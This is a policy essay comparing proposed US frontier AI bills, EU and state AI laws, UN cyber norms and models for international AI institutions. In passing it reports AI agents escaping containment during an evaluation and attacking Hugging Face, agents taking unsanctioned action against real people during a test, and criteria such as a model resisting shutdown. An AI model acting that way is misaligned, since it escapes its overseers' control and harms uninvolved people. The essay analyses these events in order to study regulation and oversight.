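Congress had three substantial AI bills before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who tests the models and what a developer must prove before going ahead.

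Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Independent organisations would check developers' work, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards for them to check it against. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

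On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system. Independent organisations would again do the testing, but a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

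The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research.

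Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included a different SAFE AI Act in a policy framework he released in July. His version would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models and would prohibit software designed to bypass their safety controls.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
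| Approval before release | No | Yes, a licence | No licence, but federal standards apply and Commerce can block |
| Internal use | Audits of self-improvement; emergency orders | Not stated; the licence covers release | Tests before internal deployment |
| Emergency powers | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce can halt a model |
| When duties start | Not stated | Not stated | Halting orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
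| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The entries come mostly from Hashim and colleagues, who give a start date only for the SAFE draft. The FRONTIER column describes the emergency power in the July bill. FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and all the details could change.

### One model under the three bills

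Suppose a developer trains a model that can take over a small, weakly defended company network by itself, as the best models in AISI's tests can. The developer wants to have its engineers use the model for a month before selling it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the engineers could start at once. Outside auditors would review the developer's safety work, and would do so more closely if the model was helping to build its successor. The developer could still release the model after a worrying report, unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. If the model made it easier to hack clinics and town councils, the harm would be serious, but a judge might doubt that the attacks were catastrophic, or that any particular one was imminent.

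Under the MONITOR Act, the engineers could probably start at once too, because the licence applies to release, but the sale would have to wait for the regulator's approval. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough to sell, whereas under FRONTIER the government has to show that it is too dangerous.

Under the SAFE draft, the engineers would also have to wait until government evaluators had tested the model. If it failed a federal standard, such as one on staying within the systems it had permission to use, the developer would have to fix the fault before its own staff could rely on the model.

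A licence for release would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by an unreleased model. The SAFE draft might not have prevented it either, since it would require an evaluation before a model goes into use, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. The draft would have helped if its standards also covered how developers contain the models they are testing, or if government staff on site had noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

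### Who should do the testing

Supporters of private testers think a government agency would be too slow. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will fail because the technology moves faster than any law. He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. A regulator can reduce this risk by assigning verifiers itself or barring careless ones, but it then needs enough expertise to recognise careless work.

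The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for regulation, says that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry to do it. But it warns that a check before release would be weak if CAISI lacked the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Public testers also make mistakes, as when AISI's own agents took unsanctioned action against real people during a test.

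On balance, government testing is the better option for now because there are few developers. But a hostile administration or a tight budget could leave the evaluators' posts empty while the law remained in force.

### Laws already in force in Europe and the states

The European Union already has a regulator for these models, though most of its powers apply once a model is on the market. The EU AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

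The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

The developer of the imagined hacking model could therefore sell it in Europe without asking permission, but would face a regulator that can enforce published duties and impose large fines. If the developer kept the model for its own engineers, it would probably fall largely outside the Act, which mainly covers models that companies put on the market. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to tell how firmly it will use them.

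American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish documents on their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

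The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer therefore might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

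California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement. These powers would resemble those in the SAFE draft, but legislators would first have to approve them, and Newsom leaves office in January.

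### Whether federal law should override the states

Technology companies want one national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions. The bill count also exaggerates the problem for frontier developers. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) discussed just three state laws aimed at them.

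The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the industry much of what it wanted. Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision makes the federal rules a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would still apply.

Some supporters of federal regulation consider this change essential. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft that preceded FRONTIER the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A weak federal law that replaces strong state laws can protect the public less than having no federal law.

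The industry's best reply is that contradictory state orders could be unworkable. One state might order a developer to shut down a model that hospitals in another state depend on. Congress could prevent such conflicts by letting only the federal regulator issue emergency orders, while leaving states free to require more disclosure and testing.

### A ban as the stricter alternative

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before building a model and get approval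 before releasing it to the public. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the penalties include breaking up companies and sending executives to prison for decades.

A ban has one advantage over the three bills, which all assume that evaluators can recognise a dangerous model in time. If their tests cannot reliably identify such a model, stopping developers from building it is safer than inspecting it afterwards.

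But a ban needs a definition that a court can apply. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: a model's ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The imagined hacking model meets the second criterion, as did the models that attacked Hugging Face. The ban would cover models that companies already sell if one criterion were enough, but if a model had to meet all of them, developers could spend years in court disputing each one.

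Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would have Congress decide whether to license any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Elected politicians would gain direct authority over the largest companies, but they would also make the case-by-case decisions that a standing expert body is supposed to keep out of politics.

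### Delay

The SAFE draft's most obvious weakness is its 18-month wait. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold during the wait.

The draft does let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately, and an agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. If approval became compulsory before the agency could test anything, it would have to approve models untested or hold up every release. These are good reasons to delay the testing rules but not to delay incident reports, which need little new expertise and which California already requires.

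Delays could continue after a regulator opened. The Food and Drug Administration generally aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. A licensing office that took that long to review a frontier model would often approve it after newer models had overtaken it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the SAFE bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency can revise a technical standard faster than Congress can amend a statute, but a deadline for each decision would protect more firmly against delay.

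### Capture by the industry

A regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises, especially when they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Aviation is the usual model for AI regulation, yet the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

AI companies are already helping to write the rules. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act,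 and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws.

The June directive gave Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved before the government acts, and judges can issue urgent orders within hours. But the threshold for an order is high. NotPetya would easily have met it, while a model that made thousands of small thefts easier might not. A company that may one day face such an order should not decide how hard it is to obtain.

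Leaving stronger state laws in place offers some protection against capture, because a company that wins over the federal regulator still has to comply with California's laws. Publishing standards also helps, because an agency could relax a secret benchmark without outsiders noticing.

### Losing ground to China

President Trump describes AI as a race and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports legislation to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

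The strength of this argument depends on the bill. FRONTIER's audits would take up little of American developers' time. A licence that took a month would add little delay, since developers already accept government access of up to 30 days under the executive order. The SAFE draft's power to limit capability growth could slow developers far more, depending on how CAISI used it.

The argument is strongest against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop advanced development for as long as it took to set up a new department and write its rules. The department would work with the State Department on an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar and Sanders answer that the danger comes from systems nobody can control, so building one first would be no victory. That answer is persuasive if loss of control is the main danger, but less reassuring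 to someone who fears a hostile government with a powerful model that works as intended.

### The president's veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member takes part, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. Even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster.

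Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and his staff have opposed regulation proposed by their own party. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Republican voters seem not to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June.

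Supporters of a federal law can point to Maloy's backing for the SAFE draft and to public opinion. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March.

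That framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which points to a possible bargain. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were already working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. Trump might sign such a law, but to get it, the sponsors of the three bills would have to give up the stronger state laws that they all now promise to preserve.

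## The case for agreed rules between states on cyber operations

People who want states to agree on rules for cyber operations argue that domestic law can't restrain the strongest attackers, because they are governments attacking across borders. A law passed by Congress would bind American developers but not a foreign intelligence service. Western governments blame the Russian military for NotPetya and North Korea for WannaCry, and no judge in Washington or Brussels can order either to stop. Only the attacking government can restrain its own hackers, and it will usually want its rivals to promise to restrain theirs.

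Most governments have something to gain from agreed limits on cyber operations, because countries that can attack power grids also depend on their own. An agreement can be useful even after a state breaks it, because the victim will find it easier to persuade allies to join in sanctions if it can point to a rule the attacker accepted.

Nuclear arms control is only a partial model for rules on cyber operations. Inspectors can count missiles, but an exploit is easy to hide because it fits on a memory stick. No government will show its exploits to inspectors, because a secret vulnerability loses its value once others know of it. Diplomats have therefore mostly tried to limit conduct rather than possession. They have sought agreement on which targets states should spare and what states should stop others from doing on their territory.

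### The eleven norms of 2015

The main result so far is a list of eleven norms that experts from 20 states wrote for the United Nations. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom took part, but Iran and North Korea did not. The *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) presents the norms as voluntary and non-binding. In December 2015 the General Assembly voted unanimously to call on all member states to be guided by the report, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

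Under eight of the norms, states should cooperate on security, consider all relevant information after an incident, help one another against criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own critical infrastructure, answer other states' requests for help, keep supply chains secure, and encourage people to report vulnerabilities. Under the other three, states should not damage critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, or attack another country's computer emergency response teams.

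Some of the wording places few demands on states. The United States accepted the norm on reporting vulnerabilities while the NSA was keeping the flaw that EternalBlue exploited from Microsoft. Under the norm, states should encourage reporting, which a government can do while keeping some discoveries to itself.

**Critical infrastructure** means the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, water and hospitals. The norm covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. Diplomats usually describe it as a peacetime rule, although the text does not use the word. It applies only when a state acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", and an army may lawfully attack some power stations in war. This condition makes the norm partly circular, because it covers only acts that the law already forbids. Each state also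 decides which of its own systems are critical, and the norm does not mention attackers who break into a grid but have not yet damaged it.

The **territory** norm asks a government not to knowingly allow anyone to launch "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs" (information and communications technologies) from its country. A government that doesn't know a server in its capital is attacking a foreign hospital has not broken this norm. Once the victim's government tells it about the attack, a companion norm asks it to respond to reasonable requests to stop it.

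The United States and Russia tested the idea of agreed rules in 2021. That May, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. American officials blamed criminals based in Russia but found no sign that the Kremlin had directed them. President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he wanted left alone. In January 2022, after an American request, Russian police arrested alleged members of another ransomware gang, which showed that Moscow could act against such gangs when it wanted to. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and the cooperation ended.

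Both norms depend on what a state knows or intends, which makes them hard to apply to AI agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person choosing the target. If a military's agent did the same to a hospital, the government could say it neither knew of nor intended the attack. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) observes that this kind of autonomy strains norms written for actions directed by people.

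### From working groups to a permanent forum

The next group of experts failed in 2017, mainly because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply to cyber operations. The General Assembly then set up both a new expert group, which the United States wanted, and a working group open to all member states, which Russia had proposed. Each reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second open working group ran until 11 July 2025, when its members agreed to create the UN's first permanent body on the subject (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

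This body, the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles. It holds a full meeting in each of the first four years and a conference in the fifth to review how it operates. One thematic group deals with specific security problems, and another helps poorer countries build skills and institutions. All decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

The Mechanism spent much of 2026 on procedure. Its opening session in March ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Members settled both points by the end of the first full meeting, held in New York from 20 to 24 July, and agreed the agenda for 2027, but they adopted no new norm. The chair counted 324 statements that week and asked delegations not to negotiate over every word of her plan for the thematic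 groups, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Those groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

Member states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. Any one state can block an applicant without giving a reason. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia rejected groups it considered politicised, while European states turned down some Russian ones. EU Cyber Direct points out that many of the excluded organisations run networks or study attacks on them. Governments own little of the internet, so they often need private experts to understand the systems they are discussing rules for.

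AI has so far been a small part of these talks. The working group's final report recognised that language models make malicious activity easier. But *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel opposed going into detail, arguing that the subject was outside the mandates of both the working group and its successor.

The Mechanism's most useful product may be a directory in which each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can contact during an incident. EU Cyber Direct lists turning this directory into a working crisis line among the most plausible early results. A call could give a government that has found planted evidence a reason to wait before retaliating, even though the call cannot prove who launched the attack.

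### How existing law applies

States already have legal duties, whatever happens to the norms. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack. The drafters wrote both in 1945 with armies in mind, so lawyers have had to decide when damage done through a computer counts as a use of force or an armed attack.

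The best-known attempt to set out rules for cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, which about twenty legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. Cambridge University Press published it in 2013 and a wider second edition in 2017. All the experts agreed on the rules, and a commentary on each rule records where they differed. The manual is an academic study that binds no state and, despite its reputation, does not represent NATO policy.

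The manual's central test treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. To make this comparison, the manual uses an expanded version of criteria proposed in 1999 by Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed the project. Schmitt offered the criteria as a prediction of what governments would consider, so they guide judgement and do not add up to a score.

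Suppose two countries are at peace, and the military intelligence service of one plants malware in the other's electricity grid. On a winter evening the malware opens the circuit breakers at several substations. About 200,000 homes lose power for six hours, until engineers close the breakers by hand. Nobody dies and no equipment breaks.

| Criterion | What it asks | The six-hour power cut |
|---|---|---|
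| Severity | How badly did people and property suffer? | Cold homes and lost business, but no deaths or physical damage |
| Immediacy | How soon did the harm follow? | Within seconds, leaving no time for talks |
| Directness | How closely did the act cause the harm? | Very closely: the malware opened the breakers |
| Invasiveness | How far did the attacker get into protected systems? | Deep inside a secured control network |
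| Measurability | Can anyone count the effects? | Yes, in homes and hours |
| Military character | Was there a link to military operations? | Some: a military service ran it, but no troops moved |
| State involvement | How close was the state to the act? | It planned and carried out the attack |
| Presumptive legality | Does international law generally leave acts of this kind alone, as it does propaganda? | No |

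Most of the answers suggest a use of force. But severity matters most, and here it is low, so lawyers could reasonably disagree. Few would deny that the attacker had used force if the malware had burned out large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, or if patients had died when a hospital's generators ran out of fuel.

How a cyber operation is classified determines what the victim may do next. On the usual reading, only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks that justify a military response. The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, so it could claim a right to fight back where many other countries could not. Even the experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet's destruction of centrifuges at Natanz amounted to an armed attack.

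If the power cut falls below these thresholds, the victim can still call it unlawful interference in its affairs or a breach of its sovereignty. It may then take countermeasures, which are non-violent acts that would normally be illegal, to make the attacker stop. But governments disagree about sovereignty too. France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, whereas Britain has denied that there is a specific rule of this kind for cyber operations. This legal doubt benefits attackers who stay below the level of force.

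### Whether states need a treaty

Russia wants to settle such questions in a binding treaty. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. The argument has some force, because a state can ignore a voluntary norm without breaking any law, and a treaty could define the thresholds that lawyers now argue over. Microsoft also proposed a convention of its own in 2017.

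Most Western governments say that existing international law already covers cyber operations. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* argues that states have repeatedly agreed that international law applies to cyberspace and now need to work out how. In the July debate on law, according to the United Nations transcript, the EU called present law "fit for purpose" and said more than 100 states had published positions on it, alone or through a regional body. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states that included Brazil, Egypt and Ghana, asked the Mechanism to test the existing rules on realistic cases, such as attacks on hospitals and water systems.

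The Pacific island states objected on more practical grounds. Many of them lack lawyers trained in this field, and they warned against negotiating new duties before they could judge where existing ones are inadequate. A treaty written now would mostly reflect the views of countries with large legal departments.

Western governments also distrust the purpose of a Russian treaty. Kommersant quotes a Russian official as saying that one of the greatest dangers is the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. That description could cover a foreign news site or an opposition group's posts as easily as malware. Another obstacle is that nobody has proposed a convincing way to verify compliance. A government that disregards the Charter's ban on force would probably not feel bound by a newer, more detailed text.

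The case for using existing law is stronger on balance, but the governments that make this case have not always acted consistently with it. African states in particular wanted the new Mechanism to include a thematic group on international law. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that the proposal disappeared from the draft after some European states and the United States worried that the group would be used to promote a treaty. Weber (2025), in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions Is Partly the Fault*, credits Germany and its partners with keeping the treaty out but criticises the Western habit of making general statements. If the remaining task is to clarify existing law, the states that defend it need a forum for doing so.

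The dispute has already set back efforts to protect civilians. According to the Stimson Center, the first draft of the working group's final report mentioned both the treaty proposals and humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects civilians and hospitals. Negotiators cut both to reach consensus. Cuba and some other governments have argued that discussing the law of war would legitimise cyberwar. Switzerland's group replied in July that leaving it out does not lower the risk of conflict and leaves civilians less protected if one breaks out. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross also pressed for humanitarian law at that meeting.

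### The Convention against Cybercrime

Binding treaties exist for computer crime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004, and 81 states, including several outside Europe, had ratified it by 2025. Russia had long objected to the convention as a threat to its sovereignty, and in 2017 proposed a UN treaty. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, tampering with data and online child sexual exploitation. Police in one member state can ask another to preserve or hand over electronic evidence and to extradite suspects. Each member must keep a contact point open around the clock.

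By October 2026 the convention had 95 signatories, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it.

Human rights organisations object mainly to the convention's broad scope. Members can request evidence on any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it involved no hacking. Some governments punish criticism of their rulers that severely, so they could use the convention to seek data about journalists in exile. The convention largely leaves safeguards to each country's own law. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because the text does not clearly distinguish breaking into a system to find a flaw from breaking in to exploit it.

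Supporters reply that a government may refuse a request that it believes is aimed at someone's political opinions, and that Iran tried and failed to delete a clause protecting human rights. But the right to refuse helps an exile only if the host government wants to use it, so it does nothing for exiles whose host is friendly with the government making the request.

The convention could eventually help with criminals like those who attacked Colonial Pipeline, but it does little about the attacks that most worry supporters of rules between states. It covers crimes by individuals and sets no limits on what armies and intelligence agencies may do. A government that ordered an attack is also unlikely to extradite its own officers.

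### Commercial spyware and the Pall Mall Process

Rules on spyware have to cover a market in which governments are the main customers. Firms such as Israel's NSO Group find or buy exploits for phones, build them into a finished product and sell it to police and intelligence services, which then need no skilled hackers of their own. Export controls and lawsuits target the sellers, but Britain and France have also tried to influence the buyers.

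Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. At a second conference, in Paris in April 2025, 21 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice. It asks states to regulate their own use of commercial intrusion tools, oversee that use independently and buy only from responsible vendors. The code also asks them to control exports and help people whom spyware has wrongly targeted. It does not seek a ban, because the governments that endorsed it accept that police may have lawful reasons to enter a suspect's phone.

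Greece, Italy and Poland all signed, although each had recently had a scandal over spyware used against journalists, activists or politicians. They may have learned from experience, or signing may have demanded little of them. Israel, home to several of the leading spyware firms, did not sign.

The United States announced in April 2025 that it would join the voluntary code. A few months later, its immigration enforcement agency revived a contract worth about $2 million with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. WhatsApp had said in January that Paragon's spyware targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. In December, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the group behind the spyware used in Greece. Neither decision necessarily broke the code, which leaves each government to judge which vendors are responsible. But US contracts will influence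 firms that hope to sell to the US government more than the code will.

### Whether agreements change conduct

The best evidence that a promise between states can work is a 2015 agreement between the United States and China. In September of that year, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary spying on governments and armies.

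The American security company FireEye counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It found that this activity fell by about 90 per cent over the last two of those years. The hacking did not stop entirely. Another company, CrowdStrike, saw groups linked to China still trying to enter American firms within a day of the agreement.

It is hard to credit the agreement with the whole decline, because FireEye dated its start to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May of that year. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. The figures include only the break-ins that FireEye detected, and some groups may have become harder to detect.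 The sharpest drop came in the months before the summit, when Washington was threatening sanctions, and China probably made and kept the promise partly to avoid them.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018, during a trade war, the senior NSA official Rob Joyce said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. China denied the accusations. After the United States imposed tariffs for other reasons, China had less to gain by holding back.

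The infrastructure norm has a poorer record. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A year later, malware blacked out part of Kyiv. The United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, though Russia denies involvement. In February 2022, about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe and cut the remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was not at war. Western governments blamed Russia for that attack too.

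Russia isn't the only state suspected of such attacks. In December 2023 a cyberattack stopped about 70 per cent of Iran's petrol stations from working, and Iran blamed a group that it links to Israel. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some communications, energy, transport and water systems for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. China rejected the claim. If the agencies are right, the group had prepared to do what the norm forbids but had not yet done it.

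Defenders of the norm can point out that the known blackouts happened in a country already in an armed conflict with the suspected attacker. No state has publicly been shown to have caused a long power cut in a country it was at peace with. But fear of retaliation would explain this at least as well as respect for a voluntary norm.

The agreement with China covered a specific act, private companies could detect many breaches, and the US government had a penalty ready. The infrastructure norm, by contrast, is worded more loosely, applies to every UN member and has no body to decide who has broken it. On the last day of the July meeting, Russia complained about an Italian delegate's remarks on attacks against Ukraine and accused Ukraine of attacking Russian civilian infrastructure. Ukraine defended the practice of naming attackers and imposing sanctions, and the chair then moved on to the next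 item.

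## The case for international institutions for AI

The UN's new cyber forum has no inspectors, so its chair could not check what Russia and Ukraine said about each other in July. Supporters of international institutions for AI hope to avoid this weakness, so they propose shared bodies with their own experts. These bodies would inform governments, write common standards or inspect the places where companies build models.

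The main argument for international institutions starts from the race to build stronger models. A company that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that slows its own companies fears giving a rival the lead. Clayton reasoned this way in September when he rejected an American pause. Supporters of shared institutions accept his premise but conclude that if nobody can safely slow down alone, competitors need a way to slow down together and to check that the others have done so.

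How much an international institution could achieve depends on what the competitors want. If the United States and China would each prefer to slow down provided the other did too, each mainly needs assurance that the other is slowing, and reliable information might be enough. If each would rather keep racing while the other slowed, an agreement would also need penalties that outweigh the expected gains from cheating. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation holds, so proposals range from a panel that writes reports to an agency with inspectors.

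### Four models

Most proposals copy one of four existing institutions: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

| Existing body | What an AI version would do | What it could demand of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assess the evidence on what models can do and what harm they cause | Nothing |
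| ICAO | Write safety standards for governments to put into law | Nothing directly, since governments would enforce the standards |
| IAEA | Check what governments declare about chips and training | Access to sites and records |
| CERN | Build and study frontier models jointly | Nothing, unless members also agreed to stop building their own |

The climate panel's scientists assess published studies rather than doing new research, and governments approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown later. The panel finished its last two full assessments more than eight years apart. An AI panel would have to work much faster, and it would have trouble getting evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. A panel that read only published work would have known nothing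 about OpenAI's research model before the model attacked Hugging Face.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. National regulators license airlines, and ICAO audits whether those regulators are competent. Much of the pressure to comply comes from access to markets, because the United States can refuse new routes to airlines from a country whose regulator falls short of the standards. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which an international body would certify countries and members would restrict trade with those that failed.

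Such a scheme needs national regulators to certify, and the United States does not yet have one for frontier models. It also needs agreement on what to test. AI testers are still learning which results predict harm, while aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is the kind of rule an AI standards body would write.

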